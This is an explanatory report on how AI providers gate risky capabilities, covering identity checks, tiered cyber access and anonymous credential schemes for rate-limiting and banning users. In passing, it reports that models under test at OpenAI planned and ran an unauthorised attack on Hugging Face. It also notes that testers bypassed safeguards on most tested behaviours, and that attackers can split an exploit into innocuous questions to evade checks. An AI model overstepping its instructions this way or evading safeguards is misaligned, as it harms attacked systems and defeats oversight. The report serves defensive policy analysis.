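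Red also requires the company to make employees log in through single sign-on, a central login that the company controls. By default, programs that use GPT-6 Cyber must connect from network addresses on an approved list. An IP address is a weak way to recognise a guest, but here it adds to other evidence, so someone who steals a company's credentials would also have to connect from one of its approved addresses.

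OpenAI forbids approved companies to resell Daybreak access or pass on customers' requests. At the guest level, a service such as Duck.ai can pool many people's questions without causing much trouble. A company approved for Red can't do this, because OpenAI vetted the company and not the people who might send requests through it.

These rules suit large firms better than independent researchers. A large firm already has registration papers, a central login and perhaps an account manager at OpenAI. A freelance researcher may have none of these. Individuals also can't currently apply for Red, though OpenAI has made a few exceptions and in August described both tiers as open to approved individuals. OpenAI also weighs an applicant's ability to strengthen the wider cybersecurity ecosystem, which an established company can usually show more easily.

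Anthropic was more restrictive than OpenAI at first. According to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026), only about 40 organisations were getting access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview in April, while OpenAI was trying to reach more defenders by verifying them. A short list of partners is easier to supervise, but it leaves most defenders without the strongest tools.

Cost is part of the problem. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* announced $1 billion in September for subsidised access, training and support to protect essential services. This could help a small utility that can't afford the service, but it doesn't give an independent researcher a way to apply for Red.

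Vetting users also does not stop a model from exceeding its instructions. Fortune (2026) reported that models OpenAI was testing in July independently planned and carried out an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI acknowledges that models with reduced safeguards carry risks from misalignment as well as misuse. Even honest, fully verified employees therefore need the precautions it recommends to customers: running the models in isolated environments, defining what they may access, and reviewing risky actions before they happen.

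### ID checks for developers

OpenAI had been checking some developers' identities for longer. Developers use its API, which lets their own programs send requests to its models. In April 2025, Singh (2025) reported in *OpenAI introduces ID verification process for access to upcoming AI models* that organisations might need a government ID to use certain future models. OpenAI said this would reduce unsafe use.

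Under the current rules in OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*, OpenAI may check a business, a person, or both, depending on the product. A business supplies details that match its official records, and a person shows a physical government ID and sometimes takes a selfie. Those who don't pass keep the access they already had, so the check only controls extra features.

OpenAI lets each person verify only one account or organisation. This is meant to make a Sybil attack, in which one actor poses as many users, harder. Opening ten ordinary accounts might take ten email addresses, but verifying ten organisations should take ten different people. Friedman and Resnick wanted something similar, a name that each person could obtain only once, but they wanted it to be anonymous, while OpenAI's check requires an identity document.

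Attackers can still try to borrow or buy identities. A selfie makes it harder to use a stolen passport, because the face has to match the photograph. It does little against someone who verifies an account and then sells it. The one-person rule limits what each seller can offer, but a group with enough money can still recruit more sellers.

Some honest people can't pass an identity check. OpenAI rejects expired documents, temporary paper licences and digital IDs, and accepts documents only from the countries and territories it supports. A person whose only ID is on a phone therefore fails for a reason unrelated to risk.

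Software can also make mistakes. *Requesting Staff Assistance*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, describes a user who was locked out after the software failed to read the language on a document. According to a reply, the system did not allow another attempt and support staff couldn't reset it. OpenAI's current rules allow retries in some cases, but employees still can't override a result or explain it in detail.

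*Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* describes a similar case with Daybreak, in which a user lost access after being approved for more than a month. OpenAI asked the user to verify again, and the system then marked the account as ineligible. This is one user's report, but OpenAI confirms that a fault in its verification process led it to remove access from some Blue users, and it apologised. It also said that reapplying did not guarantee approval.

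These cases show that identity checks can wrongly exclude people in a new way, and that those people may have no one to appeal to, though the cases don't show how often verification fails. Accounts were supposed to make enforcement fairer by giving people a history and a way to object, and part of that advantage is lost if nobody can correct the verification system.

### Claude's ID checks

Anthropic started asking some Claude users for identification in April 2026, also through Persona. It accepts a physical passport, driving licence or national identity card and, like OpenAI, rejects digital IDs. It may also ask for a live selfie. People get several attempts, and those who still can't pass can contact staff through a form. Anthropic has since added checks for businesses, which supply a legal name, an address and a registration number.

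It is less clear who has to verify their identity. Anthropic says it may ask people to do so when they use "certain capabilities", during routine integrity checks, or as part of other safety and compliance measures, which could cover almost anyone. CyberInsider noted that Anthropic's later privacy policy, effective 8 July, did not specify what would trigger a check either.

An Anthropic spokesperson described the policy more narrowly, according to TechCrunch reporting cited in SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026). The spokesperson said it applied only to a small subset of users whose accounts the company had flagged but not banned, and that verification would let them appeal instead of being suspended.

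If Anthropic uses the policy that way, its check depends on suspicion about a user's past conduct, whereas Daybreak's depends on what the user wants to do next. A security researcher who applies for Daybreak knows the conditions beforehand and can decide that the extra access isn't worth an ID check. A flagged Claude user may have to hand over a passport or lose an account that holds years of work.

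Anthropic has a reason to keep some triggers vague, because people planning misuse could use an exact list to stay just below the threshold. But it could tell users which broad categories lead to a check, how many people it checks, and how many pass. Without such figures, outsiders can't tell whether the checks are rare or fall mostly on people doing lawful but unusual work.

Identity checks also create records that somebody may steal, including facial data, which a person cannot change like a password. Under the July policy, Anthropic may collect images of identity documents, the numbers printed on them, photographs or videos of the user, and facial geometry templates, which are measurements of a face that software can compare. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users* notes that these templates may count as biometric information under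 US state laws.

Anthropic says that Persona holds the ID and selfie, and that Anthropic doesn't copy the images to its own systems, though its staff can view the records when needed, such as during an appeal. This keeps passports separate from chat records, but they could still be stolen from Persona. South Korea had a large breach of internet users' data after it introduced a real-name law. Because OpenAI also uses Persona, a breach there could affect customers of both companies. SC Media reports that users had already criticised Persona's retention of data and its ties to Peter Thiel, who has invested in both Persona and Anthropic.

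Tiered access at least reduces the number of identity documents that a company holds and could lose. A company that checks one user in a thousand collects far fewer passports than one that checks everyone. But the smaller collection may be more revealing, because it could identify people who work on computer attacks or whose accounts the company considered suspicious.

### One model with two sets of safeguards

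In November Anthropic released the same underlying model under two names. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable is open to all users and has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos through two verification programmes.

Both versions cost $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word), so an organisation can't get the less restricted version just by paying more. OpenAI likewise says that a contract or purchase alone doesn't guarantee access to Daybreak.

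This arrangement lets an accountant or a novelist use a very capable model without an ID check, because the safeguards restrict only certain subjects. Limiting the whole model to verified users would exclude many people who have no interest in hacking or viruses. But the Fable approach depends on the safeguards, and anyone who finds a reliable way around them gets the abilities of Mythos without being vetted.

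Better safeguards can also reduce the need for identity checks. When Anthropic cut Fable 5's biology blocks in August, people whose ordinary questions had set off false alarms no longer had to seek special access to get an answer. It makes sense to try improving the classifier first, since greater accuracy helps everyone, including people without identity documents.

### Checks on age

Age checks serve a different purpose from checks meant to prevent misuse, because a user's age doesn't show whether they can be trusted. Anthropic has long required Claude users to be at least 18, but the Miami Herald wrote that for most people the rule stayed in the fine print. New state and national laws are pushing platforms to check users' ages. Anthropic's July policy covers age as well as identity, and the company has listed use by minors among its reasons for banning an account after verification.

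OpenAI predicts users' ages to avoid asking most of them for ID, but this can't work properly for signed-out visitors, who have no account history. The provider could guess a visitor's age from a single conversation, but a question about fractions may come from a child, a parent or a teacher.

A provider that asks guests for proof of age must either ask again on every visit or remember the result with a cookie or another persistent identifier, which makes the visit less anonymous. A cryptographic proof could show that a guest is over 18 without revealing their name, which would spare adults the restrictions meant for minors.

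### A ladder from guest to vetted organisation

These schemes can be combined into one with five levels. No company uses exactly this version, but the upper levels closely follow OpenAI's examples. The low-risk request is for help recognising a phishing email. The dual-use request is for a working exploit for a published flaw, to check that a fix works. The high-risk request is for the model to try the exploit on a live system that the user has permission to test.

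| Rung | What the user has shown | Low-risk request | Dual-use request | High-risk request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guest | Nothing, apart from a network address and browser data | Answer | Explain the flaw and how to repair it | Refuse |
| Account | Control of a login | Answer | Explain the flaw and how to repair it | Refuse |
| Phone or payment | Control of a phone number or card | Answer | Explain the flaw and how to repair it | Refuse |
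| Verified person | ID, a selfie and a well-protected login | Answer | Write the exploit for a test machine | Refuse |
| Vetted organisation | Business records, controlled logins and an agreed purpose | Answer | Write the exploit for a test machine | Help within the agreed limits |

Under this scheme, guests, account holders and people who have given a phone number all get the same answers. An email address or a payment card is almost no evidence of whether someone should have a working exploit. These first three levels differ in how easily the provider can link requests and enforce a ban.

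Some requests should be refused however thoroughly the user's identity has been checked. In the May version of its scheme, OpenAI continued to block trusted users who wanted to deploy malware or break into other people's systems. As the invented figures above illustrate, if one mistake could do enough damage, no realistic identity check is accurate enough to justify the risk.

Identity checks that rise with the risk also depend on the provider recognising a dangerous request. Someone who splits an exploit into twenty harmless-looking programming questions may never face a check. Stricter checks on riskier requests may even encourage this, because guest access becomes the easiest way to collect the pieces.

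### Judging the request as well as the person

OpenAI relies on more than identity checks, even for users it has approved. Daybreak is off by default. Users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, have to turn Daybreak on before making a request, and programs that use the API generally have to state in the request which tier they want. If a request appears risky, OpenAI may still block it, slow it down or send it to another model.

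OpenAI has also said, in connection with Codex, that it plans to move most safety checks from the account level to the request level. This weighs against relying heavily on identity. If a system restricts a whole account because a few requests looked suspicious, a programmer can also lose access for unrelated work. Checking each request restricts only the suspicious ones, and it works for people who have never shown an ID.

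Monitoring what users write can't fully replace identity checks, because two people can send the same words for opposite reasons. But knowing who someone is only partly shows whether their request is legitimate. OpenAI wrote in May that wider access would require more confidence about who is using the model, which systems they are targeting and whether the work is authorised. A passport helps with the first of these. A verified security professional can still attack a system without permission, and an anonymous user may be testing their own website, which they have every right to do.

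In some cases the provider could check permission directly. Companies that issue security certificates for websites often ask applicants to place a particular file on the site to show that they control it. An AI provider could do the same before helping to test a live website, and the user would need only a pseudonymous account, or perhaps no account. This wouldn't help with software that anyone can download and study, because having a copy doesn't show what a person plans to do with the flaws they find.

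## The case for credentials that limit users without naming them

Friedman and Resnick proposed giving each person a single anonymous name, which requires cryptography. An anonymous credential is a cryptographic token that proves its holder is entitled to something, such as fifty questions a day, without revealing who the holder is.

Supporters argue that to control misuse, a provider must be able to stop one person from sending a million requests and to block anyone who breaks the rules. An account allows both, but it also leaves the provider with a record of everything the user has asked. Cloudflare's *Anonymous credentials* (2025) argues that a website can limit its users, or block one attacker, without identifying anyone or tracking them between requests. Mozilla's *PACT* (2026) makes the narrower claim that to limit the volume of requests, a site only needs to know that each visitor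 is subject to a limit.

Cloudflare, which protects websites from attacks, became interested in these credentials because of AI agents that browse the web for people. Thousands of agents can run on one platform and look alike to the websites they visit, so a website that blocks the platform to stop one attacker also blocks people using it for ordinary tasks, such as ordering a pizza. AI providers have the same problem with "wrappers", apps built on their models, because all of an app's users look like one customer. A credential for each user could let the provider tell them apart without learning their names.

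### Blind signatures

A provider could limit use by handing out numbered tickets, but it could also record who received each number. A blind signature prevents this by letting the issuer sign a ticket without seeing its number. David Chaum devised the method in the 1980s for electronic payments.

A toy version of RSA, a widely used signature system, shows how it works. All arithmetic is modulo 33, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 33. The issuer signs with a secret number, d = 7, and publishes n = 33 and e = 3 so that anyone can check a signature.

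1. The user picks 5 as the ticket number (the message) and 2 as a random blinding factor.
2. The user computes 5 × 2³ = 40, which leaves 7, and sends 7 to the issuer.
3. The issuer checks that the user is entitled to a ticket, then signs the 7 it received. 7⁷ = 823,543, which leaves 28, and the issuer returns 28.
4. The user divides by the blinding factor: 28 ÷ 2 = 14. The signature on ticket 5 is 14.
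5. Later the user presents 5 and 14. The provider checks that 14³ = 2,744 leaves 5, so the signature is valid.

Step 4 works because the powers 3 and 7 undo each other in this system. The user hid the ticket by multiplying it by 2³, and signing turned the 2³ back into 2, which the user could divide out.

The issuer saw 7 and 28 but never 5 or 14. Suppose another user had chosen ticket 13 and blinding factor 4. The issuer would have received the same 7, because 13 × 4³ = 832 also leaves a remainder of 7, and would have returned the same 28. That user would then have had a valid signature of 7 on ticket 13. The issuer therefore can't work out from its records which ticket it signed.

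Anyone can break a system this small by noticing that 33 is 3 × 11. Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long, and each ticket is a random string that nobody else is likely to pick. The provider keeps a list of used tickets and refuses repeats. If the issuer signs twenty tickets a day for each person, and each ticket opens one chat, nobody gets more than twenty chats a day from their own allowance.

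### Privacy Pass

Privacy Pass is a system for using blind signatures on the web. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet, published it in three documents in June 2024. RFC 9576 describes the overall design, RFC 9577 covers how a website asks for a token, and RFC 9578 covers how an issuer makes one.

*The Privacy Pass Architecture* (Davidson, Iyengar and Wood, 2024) divides the work between three parties besides the user. An attester checks something about the user, such as whether they have solved a puzzle, own a genuine device or hold a valid account. An issuer signs tokens for users who pass. The origin, which is the website or service, accepts the tokens. For an AI assistant, a phone company could confirm that someone is a customer, an independent firm could sign the tokens, and the AI company could accept them.

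One company can play all three parts, but then users' privacy is easy to lose. Suppose an AI company lets people log in to collect a token and then chat without logging in. If someone collects a token and a "guest" at the same network address spends one a few seconds later, the company can guess that they are the same person, even though the cryptography has worked. Davidson and colleagues say that a company in this position shouldn't use accounts as the proof, and that users must collect tokens well before spending them or connect through a service that hides their address.

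Companies already use blind signatures outside AI. *Probe Security Without Identification*, by OONI, a group that measures internet censorship, lists Apple's private relay and Google One's VPN among the services built on them. It also lists Signal, which uses a related kind of credential to manage private groups.

Cloudflare finds three weaknesses in the basic tokens. A user needs a fresh signature for every token, at about half a kilobyte each. A token also can't enforce a separate limit at each website, because spending the same token at two sites lets the sites link the visits. The weakness that matters most for misuse is that an issuer can't cancel a token after signing it. A provider can refuse an abusive request, but the user can keep going with the tokens that remain.

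### A daily limit and a monthly pseudonym

Newer designs give each user one long-lasting secret instead of many tickets. The issuer certifies this secret, k, without learning it, using a method like a blind signature. The user's device then makes a new tag for each request with a pseudorandom function (PRF), a formula that always gives the same output for the same inputs, but whose output looks random to anyone who doesn't have k.

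Suppose the limit L is three requests a day:

1. For the first request on Monday, the device computes PRF_k(Monday, 1) and sends the result as a tag. The second and third requests use PRF_k(Monday, 2) and PRF_k(Monday, 3).
2. With each tag the device sends a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces the provider that a statement is true without revealing the numbers behind it. Here the statement is that an issuer certified k, that the tag came from k, and that the counter i is between 1 and 3.
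3. The provider checks the proof and looks for the tag in its list of Monday's tags. If the tag is new, the provider answers.
4. For a fourth request, the device can't prove that 4 is at most 3. If it uses 2 again, it produces a tag the provider has already seen, and the provider refuses.
5. On Tuesday the date changes, so the user gets three new tags that look unrelated to Monday's.

At the end of Tuesday the provider may hold six tags from this user, but it can't tell whether one person or six people sent them. Cryptographers have worked on limits like this since at least 2004, when Teranishi, Furukawa and Sako published "k-times anonymous authentication". *STAR* (2026) is a recent version that relies on secure hardware.

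If the device instead leaves out the counter and sends PRF_k(September) with every request, the provider sees one stable pseudonym for the whole month. It can notice that the same pseudonym has asked for phishing emails on twelve different days, then warn or ban it. On 1 October the user gets a new pseudonym that the provider can't connect to the old one. Adding the service's name to the formula also stops two AI companies from comparing their users.

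The length of the period therefore determines how much the provider can notice and how long a ban lasts. A longer period also weakens anonymity. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026) found that language models can help link pseudonymous accounts to real people, and warned that the risk grows with every detail a person posts under the same name. A month of chats about a job, a town and a medical condition could identify someone even if the tag itself reveals nothing about them.

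### Credentials with a balance

The IETF's Privacy Pass group is considering two newer credentials. One, the Anonymous Rate-Limited Credential (ARC), works much like the daily tags. The issuer issues one credential, and the user can then make a fixed number of unlinkable requests with it, several at a time if needed. In Cloudflare's measurements, an issuer's server took 1.35 milliseconds to create an ARC credential good for 1,000 uses. Signing 1,000 ordinary Privacy Pass tokens one by one would take about 2.7 seconds. Checking each use took less than a millisecond, so the cryptography would add no noticeable delay to a chatbot's answer.

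*Anonymous Credit Tokens* (Schlesinger and Katz, 2026) describes the other credential, ACT, which holds a balance of credits. The user proves that the balance covers the charge without revealing the balance, and the provider returns a new credential with the remaining credits. The provider can't link one payment to the next.

A provider could use the balance to penalise bad behaviour, as Cloudflare suggests. As an illustration, a user might start with 100 credits and lose 1 for each ordinary question and 20 for each one that a classifier flags as suspicious. Someone who asked five suspicious questions would run out, without the provider ever learning that all five came from one person. The provider can also end a user's access by keeping the credential instead of returning it. ACT is therefore the closest of these designs to a record of past conduct, though the record is a single number that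 only the user can read.

A classifier that makes mistakes would also deduct extra credits from honest users. A nurse who asks about overdoses all day could lose her credits without anyone reviewing what happened, and she would have no history to cite when she complained.

### Shutting out someone nobody can name

The IETF's *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (2026), a draft on letting AI agents prove their good standing anonymously, says its scheme can't support block lists. It calls abuse controls that depend on knowing the abuser "incompatible with anonymous authentication". Older research, however, shows that a provider can ban someone without knowing who they are, although doing so takes considerable resources.

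Nymble, which Tsang and colleagues published in full in 2011, was designed to let websites block abusive visitors who use Tor, a network that hides people's addresses. One operator sees a user's network address and gives the user a pseudonym. A second operator sees only the pseudonym and issues a series of tickets for the day. If a visitor vandalises a page, the website sends the offending ticket to the second operator, which returns a key that lets the website recognise that visitor's later tickets. The visitor's earlier visits stay anonymous, and the block lasts until the end of the day or of whatever other period the operators chose. Users have to trust the two operators not to combine their records.

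BLAC, which Tsang and colleagues published in 2007, needs no such operators. Each visit leaves a tag made from the user's secret, and the website puts the tags of abusive visits on a public list. Before every new visit, the user's device proves in zero knowledge that no listed tag came from the user's secret. Someone whose tag is on the list can't produce the proof, so the website turns them away without learning who they are or which other visits were theirs.

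However, the device has to process every entry on the list. If each one took a thousandth of a second, a list of 500 would add half a second to a visit, and a list of 100,000 would add 100 seconds. An assistant with hundreds of millions of users could easily ban that many people. Researchers still draw on both schemes. *VeilFL* (2026), for example, cites them in proposing a way to hold anonymous participants accountable when they train a model together.

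The designs differ most when a provider discovers a violation late. Suppose a reviewer reads a conversation three weeks after it took place and decides that the user should lose access:

| Design | What the provider can still do to that user |
|---|---|
| Privacy Pass tokens | Nothing; any unspent tokens work until the issuer changes its key |
| ARC | Nothing; the user keeps the full allowance until the credential expires |
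| ACT | Nothing, because the provider has already returned the credential |
| Monthly pseudonym | Ban the pseudonym, if the month hasn't ended |
| Nymble | Recognise the user's later tickets, if the blocking period hasn't ended |
| BLAC | Add the visit's tag to the list, which blocks the user from then on |

A service can ban a person weeks after a violation without anyone learning their name, but only the most resource-intensive design in the table guarantees this. With less intensive designs, the service has to detect the violation quickly or accept a ban that expires at the end of the month. A temporary ban may be enough against spam, but it is much less reassuring when the user was asking how to make a weapon.

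### One credential per person

A BLAC ban achieves little if the banned user can get another secret. To prevent this, *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposes that a trusted issuer, such as a government, give each eligible person at most one credential. The holder could then prove to a website that they are a real person who hasn't already signed up there, without revealing who they are.

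The credential's holder appears under a different pseudonym at each website, so the websites can't combine their records. The holder gets only one pseudonym per website, which makes a Sybil attack much harder.

The limit of one credential per person applies to each issuer separately. If an assistant accepted credentials from three issuers, someone who qualified with all three could appear as three people. Porcelli (2026), in *Clear Human Web*, gives the general rule for a similar design, which is that a person's limit on a site is the sum of the allowances from every issuer the site accepts. If three issuers each allow 20 chats a day, the limit is 60. Accepting more issuers lets in more honest people but also raises the limit for anyone who qualifies with several.

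### Paying for answers without an account

Paid use is harder to make anonymous, because an AI company normally bills a named customer. *ZK API Usage Credits*, by Crapis and Buterin, proposes a way for people to pay for a model's answers without letting the company link their requests. The user first deposits money in a program on the Ethereum blockchain that can hold and release funds, then pays for each request with a numbered ticket and a zero-knowledge proof that the deposit covers the request.

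A request's cost isn't known until the model has finished writing, so each ticket reserves the maximum price and the company later refunds the difference. Tickets are numbered from 0, and the user may spend ticket i only if

(i + 1) × C ≤ D + R

where C is the maximum price of a request, D is the deposit and R is the total of the refunds so far. With a deposit of $100 and a maximum price of $0.20, the user can spend 500 tickets. If each answer really costs $0.05, the refunds add up to $75 by then and pay for another 375 tickets.

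A user who spends the same ticket on two different requests reveals their secret key. Each request gives the company one point on the line y = k + a × x, where k is the secret key, a depends on the key and the ticket number, and x depends on the text of the request. One point reveals nothing about k. Suppose k is 7 and a is 3, and the user spends one ticket on two requests with x = 2 and x = 5. The company receives the points (2, 13) and (5, 22). The slope is (22 − 13) ÷ (5 − 2) = 3, so k must be 13 − 3 × 2 = 7. With k, the company can take the user's deposit.

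Crapis and Buterin also want to punish people who pay properly but ask for something forbidden, such as instructions for a weapon. The user puts down a second deposit, which the company can destroy but can't keep, so the company gains nothing from a false accusation. It has to record each penalty publicly, which would let outsiders see how often it uses this power. The original post doesn't explain how the program finds the right deposit, since tickets are designed not to point to one. The program could perhaps require users to prove, before withdrawing their money, that none of their tickets had drawn a penalty, much as in BLAC.

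In a reply to the proposal, a former engineer at the AI company Hugging Face pointed out that the length and timing of answers could let a company group one user's requests. Selling answers in a few fixed sizes would hide much of this, at an estimated extra cost of 20 to 40 percent. The same commenter showed that a later version of the design would have let the company follow each user from request to request, because it would have seen an encrypted balance that it had signed itself. Crapis corrected the flaw. Another reply in *ZK API Usage Credits* noted that the deposit is public, and that a cryptocurrency exchange may know who made it.

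### What is running and what is still a design

The clearest example for chatbots is OA Chat, which two doctoral students at Stanford and the University of Michigan built. A user redeems blind-signed tickets for a temporary access key, with a new key for every session. Open Anonymity Project's *oa-chat* explains that the company running the model sees the prompts but can't tell whether 100 requests came from one person or from 100. In Brave's May 2026 podcast *Your AI Chats Aren’t Private (And How “Unlinkable Inference” Can Help)*, OA Chat's makers said that a university was paying for it and that they might have to start charging.

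Apple runs a much larger system, Private Cloud Compute, which handles requests too demanding for a user's iPhone. Apple says the system has used single-use credentials based on blind signatures since 2024. These credentials show that a request is valid without tying it to a particular user. This approach is far easier for Apple than for a chatbot open to any browser, because Apple controls the phone, the software and the servers.

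Other groups are working on general tools. In June 2026 Cloudflare announced Private Access Control Tokens (PACT) with Google, Mozilla, Microsoft and Shopify, according to rud.is' *PACT the open web doesn't need another trust oligopoly* (2026). The proposal, as quoted in the forum thread *Cloudflare, Chrome, Firefox developing Next-Gen Privacy Pass*, mentions "private AI searches", in which a user proves that they have an account in good standing without linking the search to that account. Schlesinger's *Anonymous Credit Tokens Privacy Pass Integration* reports that Cloudflare and Google are exploring these tokens as a way to limit AI agents.

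Simpler designs also exist for AI services. *A Practical and Privacy-Preserving Framework for Real-World Large Language Model Services* (Mao, Liao and colleagues, 2024) proposed a scheme for using commercial models anonymously, and Chainbound's *Private API Credits* describes how blind signatures could separate a developer's access key from their identity.

| System | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|
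| Apple's Private Cloud Compute | Running, for Apple devices |
| OA Chat | Running as a small research project; free as of May |
| Crapis and Buterin's private payments | Design; a demonstration exists, but without the request limit or the penalties |
| ARC and ACT | Draft standards; Cloudflare has a public demonstration of ACT |
| PACT | Announced; draft standards only |
| Porcelli's tokens from EU identity wallets | Design; depends on wallets due by the end of December 2026 |
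| Mao and colleagues; Chainbound | Designs |

ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini don't appear to accept anonymous credentials. Their developers have little commercial reason to offer them, since accounts help sell subscriptions, personalise answers and, in OpenAI's case, choose which advertisements to show.

### Who issues the first credential

An anonymous credential limits a person only as well as the issuer's check on who receives it. If the issuer gives one to anybody with an email address, an attacker can collect a thousand. Requiring a puzzle is hardly better, because software can now solve many of the tests websites use to recognise humans.

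Mozilla suggests relying on things that people already have and attackers can't cheaply copy, such as a phone number, a paid subscription or an established account. A subscription costs an attacker as much as it costs an honest user. Porcelli considers this a weakness, because an attacker who expects to make money can pay many times. Whether the price deters misuse depends on how many identities the attacker needs. A $20 subscription for each identity would be too expensive for a spammer who needs 10,000, but it wouldn't stop a fraudster who needs three.

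Government identity documents set a stricter limit. In Porcelli's design, a person uses an EU digital identity wallet to prove to an issuer that they hold a state-issued identity, and the issuer signs a fixed number of blind tokens. The issuer never learns which sites the person visits, and the sites never see who the person is. EU rules require each person's identity data to be unique within a member state, so in principle nobody could collect a second set of tokens.

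The wallets can't yet enforce a limit per person. The issuer recognises returning users by a pseudonym that the wallet generates, and current specifications let a user get around the limit by deleting one pseudonym and creating another. Porcelli acknowledges this and expects a later version of the wallet to fix it.

Other proofs require different kinds of trust. World, a private company, scans people's irises and says it has verified about 18 million people. *πCreds* (2026) proposes letting a language model read a person's existing documents inside a sealed-off part of a computer and certify a fact about that person, which could help people who lack a standard ID. It also warns that whoever chooses the model could secretly train it to leak private information through its answers.

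Any single proof will leave some people out, so Davidson and colleagues recommend accepting several kinds. But each additional requirement shrinks the group a user can hide in. Someone who has a valid account, a recent phone and a newly solved puzzle belongs to a smaller group than someone who has only solved the puzzle. The rud.is post objects that PACT could let a few large companies decide whom the web trusts. Mozilla answers that many organisations could vouch for users and each website could choose which of them to accept. That would spread the power more widely, but small issuers will struggle if the largest websites accept only a few big ones.

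### When people sell or lend their credentials

Anonymity makes a credential easier to sell, because nobody can trace it back to the seller. Idena, an earlier project, certified people through online tests that everyone took at the same time. Porcelli notes that its participants rented their credentials to people who controlled many at once.

Supporters reply that people who sell their credentials can only sell their own allowance. If everyone gets 50 requests a day, a spammer who needs 5,000 has to pay 100 people, who each give up their own access for that day. This makes mass abuse more expensive, but it doesn't stop someone who needs a single dangerous answer, because one borrowed credential is enough.

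Another reply is to make selling tokens risky. C4DT's *non/transferable anonymous tokens* describes tokens that a seller can't hand over without also handing over a valuable secret, such as one that controls the seller's savings. Kretzler and Li (2025), in *No Honor Among Crooks*, build on this idea and look for other ways to make buyers and sellers distrust each other.

These methods work against handing the token over, but they can't stop someone from using it on another person's behalf. A seller can keep the secret, type in the buyer's question and send back the answer. To the provider, this looks exactly like ordinary use. Ordinary accounts have the same weakness, but a provider may notice when an account's language, hours of use and topics suddenly change. When requests are unlinkable, the provider has no earlier behaviour to compare them with.

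If each person could get only one credential and a BLAC-style list could block it permanently, people would have a reason not to rent theirs to strangers, because they could lose the service for good. But the same rule would be harsh on someone whose credential was stolen and misused, because they couldn't simply get another credential and couldn't easily prove the theft without giving up their anonymity.

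### What investigators lose

Fully unlinkable credentials deprive an investigator of the linked conversations and contact details that an account provides. If a reviewer found a credible plan for an attack in one conversation, the provider could refuse to continue it but would have no name to give the police and no way to find what the same person had asked the week before. *The End Of Universal Lifelong Identifiers* (2025), which argues for anonymous identity systems, concedes that people have used anonymity tools to distribute child abuse material and move illicit money. It also accepts that real cases are too complicated for a list of revoked credentials to handle.

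The text of a conversation can still help investigators identify a user who hasn't given a name. In *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?*, Pham, Sheils and colleagues (2026) tested whether a provider could recognise people from their prompts alone. They treated the most recent quarter of two collections of real chats as anonymous and tried to match each conversation to users known from the earlier chats. In the WildChat collection, they correctly identified at least one conversation for up to about 10 percent of the known users. Among programmers using coding agents, the figure was 50 to 75 percent, though this group had only about 30 people. Rewriting the prompts to hide personal style made little difference.

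Pham and colleagues' matching method threatens the anonymity that some users expect from a credential, but it helps investigators only modestly. The method was set so that it wrongly matched 10 percent of the people who were new to it. At that rate, about 1,000 of every 10,000 new people would have at least one conversation attributed to somebody else. An investigator might use such a match as a lead, but a provider that banned people on this basis would punish many innocent users.

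Supporters of these credentials have a stronger case when they compare them with guest access than with accounts. A credential with a daily limit and a pseudonym that changes each month would let the provider enforce usage limits more firmly than it can with guests, link a user's conversations within the month, and maintain a ban when the user switches browsers. Investigators would lose information only where the credential replaced an account, so a provider could offer it to guests and still require accounts or identity checks for riskier uses.

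Some designs also let an authority identify a user in serious cases. Each request carries the user's identity in encrypted form, and only the holder of a special key, perhaps a court, can read it. This would restore much of what investigators lose when users are anonymous. But the same key would reveal every user's identity, so the dissidents and abuse survivors who most need anonymity would have to trust the key's holder and any government that might later demand the key.

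## How much misuse detection depends on linking one person's requests

No provider has published how much misuse looks harmless until someone reads several requests together, so the evidence comes from individual cases and experiments, most of them less than two years old.

### Where misuse becomes visible

The table sorts real cases by how much a reviewer has to see to notice the problem. The election and spam cases come from Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, which describes how Anthropic studies the use of Claude. The other two come from Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*.

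| What a reviewer has to see | Real case | What the provider has to link |
|---|---|---|
| One request | Before the 2024 US elections, people asked Claude for campaign material, which Anthropic forbids | Nothing |
| One conversation | The person who set off a bomb in a vehicle outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025 had asked ChatGPT about explosive targets, the speed of ammunition and fireworks law in Arizona | The messages in one chat |
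| One person's separate conversations | People applying for remote jobs under false identities got help with cover letters and interview answers | That person's visits |
| Many accounts | A network of automated accounts asked Claude for search keywords on the same topic, to produce spam | Similar requests from different accounts |

The Las Vegas case could belong in either of the middle rows, because Brown and colleagues don't say whether the questions came in one chat. If they did, the provider could have assessed them together by checking the whole conversation, which it can also do for guests. If they came on different days, the provider would have needed an account or a persistent cookie to link them. Even linked questions might not have revealed misuse, because a hobby shooter might ask the same three.

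The fake job applicants were harder to spot because honest applicants ask for the same help. Other misuse depends on volume. In the 2026 distillation campaigns, developers collected huge numbers of a rival model's answers to train their own.

Monitors can catch much of the misuse that shows in one request or one session. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) compared several monitors on 1,000 harmful requests about known hacking techniques and 750 harmless security questions. Classifiers built on language models did best when false alarms had to be rare. The paper also tested a probe, which reads a model's internal activity. Outside testers had got past the model's safeguards on 77 of 88 harmful behaviours, but with the probe running, only 16 still had a successful attack that went unflagged.

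### A rare misuser and an imperfect classifier

Linking a user's conversations can help even when each harmful one is recognizable on its own, because classifiers make mistakes and misuse is rare. Suppose one of a service's 10,000 users is misusing it, and each user has 20 conversations. A classifier flags 30 percent of the misuser's conversations and 0.1 percent of everyone else's. Thirty percent is realistic for some kinds of misuse, since Tamkin and colleagues found that Anthropic's classifiers flagged 31 percent of the conversations in a group devoted to unrestricted role-play on sensitive themes.

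If reviewers judge each flagged conversation alone:

1. The misuser produces 20 × 0.3 = 6 correct flags.
2. The other 9,999 users have 199,980 conversations, which produce 199,980 × 0.001 = about 200 false flags.
3. Only 6 of the 206 flags are right, or about 3 percent.

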